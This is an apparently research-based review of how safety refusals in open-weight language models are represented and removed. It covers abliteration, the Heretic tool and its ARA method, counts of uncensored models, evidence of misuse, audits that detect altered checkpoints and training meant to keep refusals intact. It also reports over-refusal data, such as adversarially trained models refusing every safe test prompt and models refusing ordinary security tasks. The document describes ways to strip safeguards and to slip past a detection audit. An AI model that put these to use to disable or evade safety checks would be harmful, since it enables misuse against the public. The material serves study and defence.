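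Other evidence supports a simpler account, at least for steering. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews this dispute and cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that moving along one dimension is enough to control refusals triggered by safety concerns. It also describes evidence from Llama 3 8B that one dominant direction governs refusal while smaller ones, including one linked to role-play, modify it.

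The results of Wang and colleagues are compatible with those of Piras and colleagues. A push along one direction can make a model refuse even if refusal normally uses several. Removing that direction may still leave enough signal elsewhere for the model to refuse some requests. Young similarly notes that a representation with many dimensions does not prove that an attacker must remove many of them.

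### Why refusal may end up in few dimensions

Many features of a request can affect whether a model refuses, but at the start of its answer the model usually either refuses or begins to help. A single number can represent a choice between two outcomes, so training plausibly leads a model to combine these features into one signal that later layers can use. This argument is conjecture. The design of these models doesn't require a single signal, and a model could in principle have several mechanisms, each sufficient to cause refusal.

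Labunets offers a more specific explanation, which starts with the first word of a refusal. A model has an output vector *w* for every token in its vocabulary, and it favours tokens whose vectors line up with its final activation. Suppose a training example says that the answer should start with token *r*. The training loss then pushes the final activation in the direction

*w*_*r* − (average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities)

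If a vocabulary has only two tokens, "I" with vector (1, 0) and "Sure" with vector (0, 1), and the model gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%, the weighted average of the vectors is (0.2, 0.8). When the example refusal starts with "I", the push is (1, 0) − (0.2, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.8), towards "I" and away from "Sure". If thousands of refusals open with "I", training pushes the activations for those harmful requests in nearly the same direction, provided the model's other predictions don't vary too much.

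Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. For a set of vectors, it is the total of their squared lengths divided by the largest part of that total that any one direction captures. Vectors along a single line have a stable rank of 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) together have a stable rank of 2. For the opening tokens of the training refusals, the formula becomes

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common token)

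This gives 1 if every refusal begins the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common.

In OLMo 2 1B, Labunets took the activation for each of 60 harmful prompts and subtracted the average harmless activation. These vectors had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. A large average across the vectors would keep the stable rank low even if they also differed in smaller ways, so the result shows that one component dominates but doesn't rule out others.

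The formula for the push on the final activation is exact, and Labunets proves the link between opening tokens and stable rank. But it is still a conjecture that these pushes create the refusal direction attackers remove from the middle layers, because training changes activations only indirectly, through the weights, and a finished model has gone through many kinds of training.

To test the conjecture, Labunets measured how one small training step on refusals shifted the model's activations. On average, they moved along the refusal direction, but they moved the opposite way when the training target was a compliant answer or random English words. The match was only partial. At the middle layer tested, the main axis of the shift had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction, and the shift's smaller directions depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the target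 was a refusal.

### Training with more varied refusals

If repeated openings concentrate refusal, varied openings might spread it across more directions. Labunets tested this by training versions of OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens. To make the comparison fair, Labunets used the first checkpoint of each version that refused at least 60% of the questions.

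Versions trained on more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction reduced their refusals less. The method could take developers little extra work, since it only requires different wording in the training examples. But Labunets tested only one small model on harmless questions, and did not test an attacker who removes several directions. Spreading a signal over four directions doesn't mean each could cause refusal alone, so the model may still have no backup. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

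Getting variety from the training data into the model may also be difficult. In a separate test on the unmodified model, Labunets found that a dataset's example answers opened in much more varied ways than the model's own refusals.

### Training against live attacks

*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a stronger form of training, called R2D2, with ordinary fine-tuning on general conversations, using Mistral 7B. R2D2 maintains a pool of harmful requests with attack text attached, keeps updating that text with GCG's automated search, and trains the model to refuse the requests.

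During training, they tested both versions on the same fixed set of attacks. They also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Training step | Attack success, R2D2 | Safe prompts refused, R2D2 | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Safe prompts refused, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.5% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 57.0% | 8.0% |
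| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% | 58.8% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% | 57.8% | 7.6% |

At first, R2D2 stopped every attack in the fixed set but also refused every safe prompt. As it began to answer safe prompts again, attacks began to succeed again. The final version looks much safer than the ordinary one on the fixed set, but new GCG attacks generated against the model at steps 250 and 500 succeeded 41.5% and 61.3% of the time.

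Lan and colleagues also tracked the direction that best controlled refusal without greatly changing the model's output on safe prompts. During R2D2 training, this direction was in a late layer through step 100 and then moved to an early one. The effective rank, another measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, stayed near 1.24 throughout. The training changed where the model represented refusal without spreading it over many more dimensions.

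The size of the change did not explain the model's resistance to attack either. The main directions rotated more under ordinary fine-tuning, which left the model easier to attack. Intervening on the best direction late in R2D2 training could restore refusal of harmful requests, but the model then refused more safe prompts and became less useful.

Lan and colleagues averaged over all harmful prompts before comparing the directions from different places in the model, so separate directions for crime and hate speech would have merged into one average. Their effective rank therefore does not measure the variety that Joad and colleagues found. It shows that the average refusal signal remained simple in one model and one training run, but individual kinds of refusal could still have become more distinct.

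### When ablation stops working

In one case, training did produce a model that kept refusing after ablation. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama 3 8B on three ordinary tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Such training can weaken refusal, so they mixed in 500 safety examples, 350 of them harmful requests paired with refusals. They trained one version to produce the example answers and another to match the original model's predictions on the same examples.

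They then recomputed the refusal direction for each trained version and ablated it. This removed 71% of refusals from the version trained to match the original model, close to the 69% for the original, but only 6% from the version trained on the example answers. The gap persisted when they repeated the training with different random seeds for one order of the tasks. On Mistral 7B the gap was smaller, at 32% against 19%.

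Ruellan and Benavides-Prado warn that this doesn't prove refusal became multidimensional, because they tested only one layer and a different single direction might still remove refusal. Over-refusal might also explain the result, though they did not test this. The Llama version that resisted ablation refused 24.9% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 4.8% in the original model, and they had used safe XSTest prompts to compute the direction. If a refusal signal appears on both harmful and harmless prompts, subtracting one set's average activation from the other's cancels part of that signal, so the difference in means would be a poor guide to the direction an attacker needs.

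Even if training gave a model several independent ways to refuse, an attacker could fine-tune the model without estimating any direction. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples and tracked its refusal cone. Activations on harmful requests aligned less and less with the original cone, the cone itself shifted, and the attack success rate rose. They propose penalising changes along the cone's directions during training. This could help a company adapt a model without weakening its refusals, but an attacker with the weights can leave the penalty out.

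## Heretic and the automation of refusal removal

In 2024, an attacker removing a refusal direction had to adapt research code to each new model and judge whether the edit had worked. Heretic, a free program by the software developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, does both automatically. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub said users needed no knowledge of how language models work inside, according to Punto Informatico's *Heretic elimina i limiti di sicurezza dell'AI, perché è pericoloso*.

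Weidmann released Heretic in November 2025 and ended its development a year later, shortly before his death, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*. By February 2026, other programmers had made 836 copies of the code on GitHub, so it is about as hard to withdraw as an open-weight model.

### What the program automates

Later versions of abliteration let the user choose how strongly to remove the refusal direction and in which parts of the model. If the edit is too weak, the model keeps refusing, and if it is too strong, the model loses abilities. Heretic searches for these settings automatically. It makes a candidate edit, scores the result, and uses the scores so far to choose the next candidate.

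Each candidate gets two scores. One is the share of harmful test prompts for which the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. The other measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions for the first token of its answers to harmless prompts. This second score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities:

divergence = sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

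Here *p* is a token's probability in the original model and *q* its probability in the edited one. The divergence is zero if the edit changes none of these probabilities. Suppose the original model starts an answer with "Sure" 80% of the time and "I" 20% of the time, and the edit changes these to 60% and 40%. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4), or about 0.09.

Both scores are quick to compute but crude. In the November 2026 study *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young compared the keyword counts with classifications by WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 42 edited models. The two agreed on average but differed by 7 percentage points on a typical model, and either could be higher. Across 56 edited models, the divergence score had almost no correlation with the change in scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, so it did not show how much ability a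 model had lost.

### How much skill and time it saves

Reporters at the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Heretic's user types two lines of instructions. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab.

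Search time depends on the model, the hardware and how many candidates the program tests. In Young's November 2026 study, a search using the older, direction-based methods took a median of 18 minutes on a single data-centre GPU for models of 22 to 32 billion parameters.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested Heretic and three other refusal-removal tools on 16 models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters. Heretic worked on all 16, while one of the other tools worked on only five because it relied on a research library that supports few model designs. Heretic's broad compatibility helps attackers who lack the skill to adapt code.

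In the 2025 comparison, two simpler tools that make one edit without a search did less damage than Heretic, although Punto Informatico described Heretic as more precise than anything before it. The simpler tools lowered scores on grade-school maths problems by an average of 0.28 and 0.13 percentage points across three models. Across all the tools and models tested, the change ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. One of the simpler tools finished in about two minutes, while Heretic took between 30 and 110.

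Anyone can download an altered copy of a model once one exists, so Heretic matters most to the people who make those copies and to anyone who wants to alter a model too new to have one. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. In 2024, a high-quality altered copy of Llama 3 70B took 20 days to appear. The comparison is loose, because the 90 minutes is Weidmann's own account and a fast edit may be of poor quality, but it suggests that developers can no longer count on a few weeks before someone removes a new model's safeguards.

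### Removing refusal without finding a direction

In its first year, Heretic relied on estimating a refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had. Weidmann released version 2.0 in November 2026. By default, it uses Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), a method that doesn't estimate a direction.

ARA uses an optimiser to adjust the weights of each part of the model it edits. The aim is to move the part's outputs on harmful prompts towards its outputs on harmless prompts, while keeping the outputs on harmless prompts unchanged.

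A two-number example shows how ARA can succeed where removing one direction fails. Suppose one part of a model outputs (1, 1) for harmless requests, (5, 1) for requests about crime and (1, 5) for requests for hate speech. If the two harmful kinds are equally common, their average is (3, 3), so the difference in means is (2, 2). Removing that direction turns the three outputs into (0, 0), (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Both harmful outputs still differ from the harmless one, so a later layer could still use the difference to refuse. ARA instead aims to bring both harmful outputs close to (1, 1) while leaving the harmless output at (1, 1).

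The method doesn't depend on whether refusal occupies one direction, a cone or eleven overlapping directions. It can affect any refusal mechanism that shows up in the outputs of the edited parts, though the complexity of its edits is limited. Young notes that the optimiser may overfit to the prompts it works with and do less well on others.

### Whether attackers still need to understand refusal

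Heretic's users never needed to know what a refusal direction was. With ARA, the program no longer needs to find one either.

ARA still draws on the earlier research. Like directional ablation, it compares harmful prompts with harmless ones and needs no example answers. It also relies on the idea that a fairly small change to the weights can stop refusal without ruining the model. But as in fine-tuning, an optimiser finds the change, and nobody has to know what it means.

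The Gemma and OLMo models in Young's 2026 study show how optimisation can replace diagnosis. These models rescale the output of each part before adding it to the residual stream, which can restore part of a direction that an attacker has removed. In the example above, the edited output (2, −2) has no component along (2, 2), because its two numbers sum to zero. If the model then doubles the first number, the result is (4, −2), which has a component along (2, 2).

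Young devised a correction for this and applied it to one of the direction-based methods. With the correction, the edited Gemma 4 31B refused about 20% of harmful prompts, down from 40.4%, but it scored an average of 21.4 points lower than the original model on five ability tests. Without the correction, ARA left only 0.6% of refusals on the same model. None of the 42 main edited models, which include those made with ARA, lost more than 4.2 points on average.

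If this result holds more widely, attackers with a good optimiser have little use for a more detailed account of how refusal works. Defenders may have more to lose, because some proposed defences make the refusal direction hard to estimate, and Young warns that these may be less useful against a method that never estimates it.

### Whether newer models are harder to strip

Weidmann wrote that older models "can usually be decensored quite easily with standard abliteration". He said he built ARA because this method, directional ablation, tended to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. If he was right, developers had made progress against this 2024 attack, and ARA undid that progress.

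Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. In the four main pairs, the newer release came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. Young used Heretic 2.0 to edit every model with three direction-based methods and with ARA, and applied a fourth direction-based method to the pair of small models. Every run used the same prompts, planned number of candidates and limit on first-token divergence. The edited models then responded to 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used, and WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not.

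The first three columns of figures below give the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The direction-based column averages the methods. The last two columns give the lowest refusal rate any of the methods reached on each model.

| Older and newer release | Before editing | After direction-based removal | After ARA | Lowest rate reached, older | Lowest rate reached, newer |
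|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% | 18.0% |

After direction-based removal, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. After ARA, they kept between 26 points less and 34 points more. The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's account best, because the two unedited models refused about equally often and the direction-based methods did much worse on the newer one, while ARA did not. The Gemma pair supports his account more weakly, and the other two main pairs don't support it. The newer large Qwen model still refused 40.4%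 of prompts after ARA, compared with 14.0% after one direction-based method.

An attacker can try every method and keep the best result, so the last two columns better reflect the threat. Each newer model fell to 18% or lower under at least one method. By this measure, refusal was somewhat harder to remove from the newer release in three pairs, about as hard in the Mistral pair and much easier in the Gemma pair.

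Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Heretic's search is partly random, and Young ran it only once for each method on each of the larger models. On the two small models, a second run changed the refusal rate in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. The 14.2-point gap between the two small models after ARA fell to zero in the second run.

Young used these repeats to estimate a standard deviation of 9.15 points for a single run. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of

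√(9.15² + 9.15²) ≈ 12.9 points

A 20-point gap between two models edited once each could therefore easily be noise. Averaging three methods reduces the noise, so the OLMo increase stands out, with a 95% interval of about 22 to 52 points.

The size of the noise may also depend on the refusal rate, since a model that refuses 1% of prompts can't drop by nine points. Young's alternative estimate for a single run is 0.83 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the refusal rate. This gives about 21 points at a rate of 50% and about 4 points at 5%. The ten repeats couldn't show which estimate was better. Of all the changes after editing, only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal exceeded the noise under both. Even that increase wouldn't exceed the noise under the second estimate if the true noise were at the top of the estimated range.

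The results also depended on the choice of prompts. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all of them requests for malicious code, and the rest came from four public test sets. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 6.8 points lower on the public prompts.

Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models, and Young did not have people read the answers. WildGuard and the OLMo models have the same developer, and the OLMo training data include prompts from WildGuard's dataset. With a second automatic judge, the OLMo increase was similar, at 32.3 points instead of 36.9, though two judges can share errors. A separate classifier marked only about three quarters of the non-refusals from the larger edited models as harmful.

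The fixed search budget makes the newer models look more resistant than they are. Young also tested eight altered models published by others, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same model. A public version of Qwen 3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's version, and a public version of Olmo 3.1 32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average ability scores stayed within a point of the originals'. The OLMo result therefore shows that one class of attack became less effective on one newer model, but anyone willing to search longer or use another method could still remove nearly all of its refusals.

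It is unclear why Olmo 3.1 resisted the older methods. Young mentions Labunets's finding about varied refusals as a possible cause, but didn't measure how many dimensions refusal occupies in either model. The newer OLMo model's different attention design could also have contributed, as could its later layers, since later layers in some models can partly make up for an edit.

### Using the attack as a test

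Developers can run Heretic on their own models before release to test them against a tool that real attackers use. Such a test would once have required a specialist, but now it mainly takes computer time. For models of 22 to 32 billion parameters, Young's median search with ARA took 81 minutes on one GPU, so even a small laboratory could run this test.

However, a single run could badly mislead the developer. The simplest direction-based method left Gemma 4 31B refusing 90.1% of the harmful prompts, slightly more than the 89.3% it refused before the edit. A developer who stopped there might have concluded that the model was immune to refusal removal, but ARA reduced the figure to 0.6%. Young recommends using at least one method of each kind, repeating each search, drawing prompts from more than one source, and having people read a sample of the answers, especially those where the automatic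 judges disagree.

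## Uncensored models in circulation

Someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse doesn't have to run Heretic or any other tool, because other people have already altered thousands of models and uploaded the copies to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open-weight models. These copies are the clearest sign of what attackers have gained outside the laboratory, though counting them is much easier than finding out what people do with them.

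### How many there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 models from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. One ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had 38.4 million. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so someone who loads the same model on five rented machines can add five to the total. The search words also included "roleplay", which picks up models trained to play fictional characters, some of which may refuse as often as any other model.

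10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates original uncensored models from repackaged copies. It lists 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so the model fits on an ordinary computer. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the search results and did not check GPT-5's labels against human labels.

The compressed copies make an uncensored model hard to withdraw, because deleting the original leaves them in place. Three accounts produced 52% of them. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models still circulate. Acting against a few large repackagers would affect more models than acting against the 1,055 or more accounts that make the originals. The effect might not last, because repackaging is largely automatic and others could take it over.

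Not all of these models came from research on refusal. Both counts include models altered by fine-tuning, and some of those were public before anyone published a refusal direction. The developer Eric Hartford released one in 2023 that he had trained on data with the refusals removed (*what does abliteration actually cost*). *Malla* (2024), a study of chatbot services built for malicious use, found that some of them were repackaged uncensored models.

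Abliteration has since become more common than fine-tuning as a way to uncensor models. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, and that these outnumbered models altered by other methods.

Heretic seems to have sped up the release of uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, people released about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after Heretic's release, other methods produced about 0.46 × 338 ≈ 155 models a month, well above the earlier 89. So Heretic explains much but not all of the increase, and some of its users would have altered models another way without it.

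### How soon they appear

Neither count measured the delay between a model's release and its first uncensored copy. Sokhansanj noticed that the number of altered models tended to jump after major releases, but the evidence on speed comes from single cases. The company Engenious writes on its blog that Qwen 3.8 27B came out on 14 August 2026 and that an abliterated copy followed the next day. By 17 August, that copy had 4,285 downloads. This account is unconfirmed and covers one popular model. It is consistent with Weidmann's claim to have uncensored Gemma 4 within 90 minutes, but less popular or very large models may take longer.

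### What they agree to do

An uploader's "uncensored" label doesn't prove that a model complies with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 such requests. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of them, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its compliance verdicts matched Sokhansanj's for 99.7% of a sample of 300. Some requests tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, and ordinary models often answer those requests, so the averages don't measure how dangerous the models are.

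The organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested more dangerous requests in a pilot study published in July 2026. Its staff graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list. Each request came in three versions, stating a harmful purpose, no particular purpose or a research purpose. The testers asked each question once and used no jailbreaks.

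Two of the 27 models were public copies with their refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Many answers from ordinary models were also a concern. About a third of all answers gave more help than a comparable web search would have. Models refused outright only 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they gave the content after a warning. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the same request claimed a research purpose instead of a harmful one, so someone willing to lie about their purpose could get a good deal of help without an uncensored model.

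The pilot supports the claim that altered models comply with nearly every request, though it tested only two of them. Their compliance rates don't show how often their answers were correct.

### Compliance and competence

Removing refusal makes a model more willing to answer, but it doesn't teach the model anything. For a harmful request,

chance of a useful answer = chance that the model complies × chance that a compliant answer is correct

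Suppose one compliant answer in five is correct. If the model's compliance rate rises from 10% to 47%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 2% to 9.4%. If its answers are never correct, the chance stays at zero however often it complies.

In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) measured models' willingness and ability separately. They removed a refusal direction from the activations of three small Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). They gave the models 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten harmful requests. For comparison, they removed a random direction, removed four refusal directions at once, and fine-tuned the models on security work.

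| Version of the models | Score on security tasks (0 to 1) | Security tasks refused | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 17% | 10% |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 11% | 10% |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 11% | 47% |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.51 | 9% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 13% |

Removing one refusal direction made the models comply with almost five times as many harmful requests but barely improved their security work, which is a good reason not to treat compliance as ability. However, the two results come from different prompts, and reducing refusals could not have raised the security score much. The original models already attempted 83% of the security tasks. Removing the direction cut refusals by 6 percentage points, so even perfect answers to every newly attempted task would have raised the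 score by only about 0.06. The models lost most of their marks on tasks they attempted and got wrong, which removing refusal can't fix. Fine-tuning on 240 examples of security work helped much more.

The figures for harmful requests are also rough. Each is based on 30 answers, ten from each model, so the increase was from 3 answers to 14. Simple rules counted an answer as unsafe if it didn't refuse and contained procedural language, whether or not the procedure would work. Removing four directions left harmful compliance at its original level, which is odd because removing more directions suppressed refusal better in other studies. In an earlier pilot with fewer prompts, removing one direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12.

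### How far open models trail closed ones

An uncensored model's abilities depend mainly on the model it was made from. Many uncensored models in circulation are small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on laptops and home graphics cards. These models are far weaker than the best closed ones.

The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best models by about three months on average. According to NPR, the *International AI Safety Report* puts the gap at less than a year.

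General estimates can understate the gap in a particular dangerous skill. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a 32-step cyberattack exercise, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

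The institutes tested the hosted version. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, eleven days after it opened hosted access. Since then, anyone with enough hardware has been able to try to remove the model's remaining refusals. Few individuals can run a model that large at home, but a company or a state could run it and offer it to others as a service.

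Security researchers told NPR that companies using the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws may keep an advantage over attackers who use open ones. That advantage lasts only until open models catch up, and it doesn't help organisations that are slow to install the fixes.

### What people use them for

Nobody can monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, so the evidence about how people use uncensored models is indirect. 10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that use or recommend these models and found 1,643. General chatbots made up the largest group, at 37%. An automated classifier labelled 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, with purposes such as hacking, fraud and writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. 10a Labs didn't check these labels by hand, and a program advertised as a malware generator may not produce malware that works.

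The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before Heretic existed, and 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download a model and run it at home. Tools that make models easy to run may matter as much for misuse as tools that make refusals easy to remove.

Uncensored models have some clearly legitimate uses. Security workers need to discuss attacks to prevent them, and the original models in Isaac and Gervais's test refused 17% of authorised defensive tasks. Removing refusal can also help researchers tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused. A terrorism researcher told NPR that police could use altered models to simulate possible attacks. Weidmann objected more broadly to a few companies deciding what a model may say.

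Some researchers also publish altered models. Young released the edited small models from the 2026 study and put five larger ones behind an access request that Hugging Face approves automatically. Publishers may face few legal obstacles. The Mistral licence that Young checked permits altered copies for non-commercial research and has no provision on safety behaviour.

These needs don't always require a model that never refuses. In Isaac and Gervais's test, fine-tuning on security tasks ended refusals of legitimate work and raised harmful compliance only from 10% to 13%. Removing a refusal direction helped much less with legitimate work and raised harmful compliance much more.

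### What is known about harm

The known cases of misuse are mostly anecdotes. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. On a cybercrime forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither account shows that an attack or fraud followed.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases involved at least 11 tools, and the totals don't separate uncensored models from ordinary ones, so it is unknown how many crimes uncensored models have made possible. The supply of uncensored models has grown quickly, but harm may not have grown as fast, because some people download them out of curiosity or for legitimate work, and some criminals would have managed with an ordinary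 chatbot or a search engine.

### Testing whether someone has removed refusal

Both counts relied heavily on the labels that uploaders gave their models, so they could miss an altered model with an ordinary name. A company that downloads such a model might offer it to customers without knowing that its refusals are gone. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) uses the research on refusal to build a test for such alterations. The test compares a suspect checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights) with a trusted copy of the original.

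One part of the audit measures activations. The auditor finds refusal directions in the original model, then measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along them in both models:

*ρ* = gap in the suspect model / gap in the original

In the earlier two-number example, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are 4 apart along the refusal direction. Ablation reduces that gap to 0, so *ρ* = 0 / 4 = 0. For an unaltered model, *ρ* = 1. This measurement is specific to refusal, but it can miss an edit that removes refusal along other directions.

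The audit also compares the weights. The auditor subtracts one model's weights from the other's and measures how concentrated the change is. The change in any block of weights is a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The share of the strongest is

*E* = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Removing one direction changes a block by a single pattern, so *E* is 1. If the change has two patterns with strengths 3 and 1, *E* is 9/10. This measurement detects many edits that the activation gap misses, but also reacts to some harmless changes, such as merging two models. Hurtado puts both measurements on a common scale and adds them, so a low *ρ* and a high *E* each raise the score.

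Hurtado tested the audit on 57 public uncensored models and 37 harmless modifications of similar models. A randomly chosen uncensored model scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. This fell to 84% when the audit used activations alone and 90% when it used weights alone. With a cut-off chosen on these same models, the audit missed 4 of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones.

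A fairer test sets the cut-off on some model families and applies it to a family left out. In this test, the audit caught 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. The 11% figure is imprecise because there were so few models, and its 95% interval runs from 3% to 22%.

Even an 11% false positive rate would produce many false alarms on a site where uncensored models are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are uncensored. The audit would flag about 90 of those and 1,089 of the other 9,900, so only about one in thirteen flagged models would be uncensored. Hurtado intends a flag to prompt a manual review, not an automatic ban, but a large platform would have many reviews to do.

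An uploader can defeat the audit by falsely naming an already uncensored model as the original. The two models then look alike, and the uploaded model passes. This worked for both models Hurtado tried it on. The auditor therefore needs a reliable record of the original weights, such as one signed by the developer.

An attacker who knows how the audit works can also train a model to pass it. Hurtado did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to all 20 test prompts and scored about one percentage point lower on MMLU and six points lower on grade-school maths. This is only one small model, but it shows that passing the audit doesn't guarantee that a model still refuses.

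Hurtado did not test Heretic's newer method, ARA, which could pose a further problem for detection. In Young's study, the direction-based methods used at most six patterns to change each edited block of weights, while ARA could use up to 50. If 50 patterns were equally strong, *E* would fall to 0.02. The activation measurement might still catch the edit, because ARA is designed to make a model process harmful prompts as it does harmless ones, which should shrink the gap between the two.

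Strengthening a model's refusals also affects the weight measurement. Hurtado added refusal training to an abliterated model, which then refused every test request, but *E* stayed at 1. None of the 37 harmless models had been strengthened in this way, so the audit may produce more false alarms if developers begin to protect their models against abliteration.

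## Training refusal to survive removal

An audit can detect an altered model only after someone has removed its refusals. Developers would rather release models whose refusals are hard to remove, and since 2024 several groups have used the refusal direction to train such models. Most of them include the attack in training by removing the refusal direction from the model and training it to refuse anyway.

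### Learning to refuse without the direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first measured how four kinds of jailbreak changed the activations of three models. Jailbreaks are prompts worded to make a model comply with a harmful request. Successful ones tended to push the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the jailbreaks stopped working.

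Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar effect with one suffix on one small model. If many jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a developer can imitate them by ablating that direction during training, without having to search for jailbreaks.

This is the idea behind their method, ReFAT. ReFAT uses the same example refusals as ordinary safety training but ablates the refusal direction for some of them, so the model has to produce the refusal by other means. For each harmful request, the training minimises

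loss = *p* × (loss with the direction ablated) + (1 − *p*) × (loss with activations unchanged)

Each loss is low when the model gives the example refusal. If *p* is 0.5, about half of the refusal training runs with the refusal direction ablated. The model also trains on harmless requests with nothing ablated, so that it stays helpful. The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so the software remeasures it every few steps. The finished model runs without ablation.

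Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT by ablating the refusal direction and measuring how often the models then complied with harmful requests. They compared ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data.

| Model | Original | After ordinary refusal training | After ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

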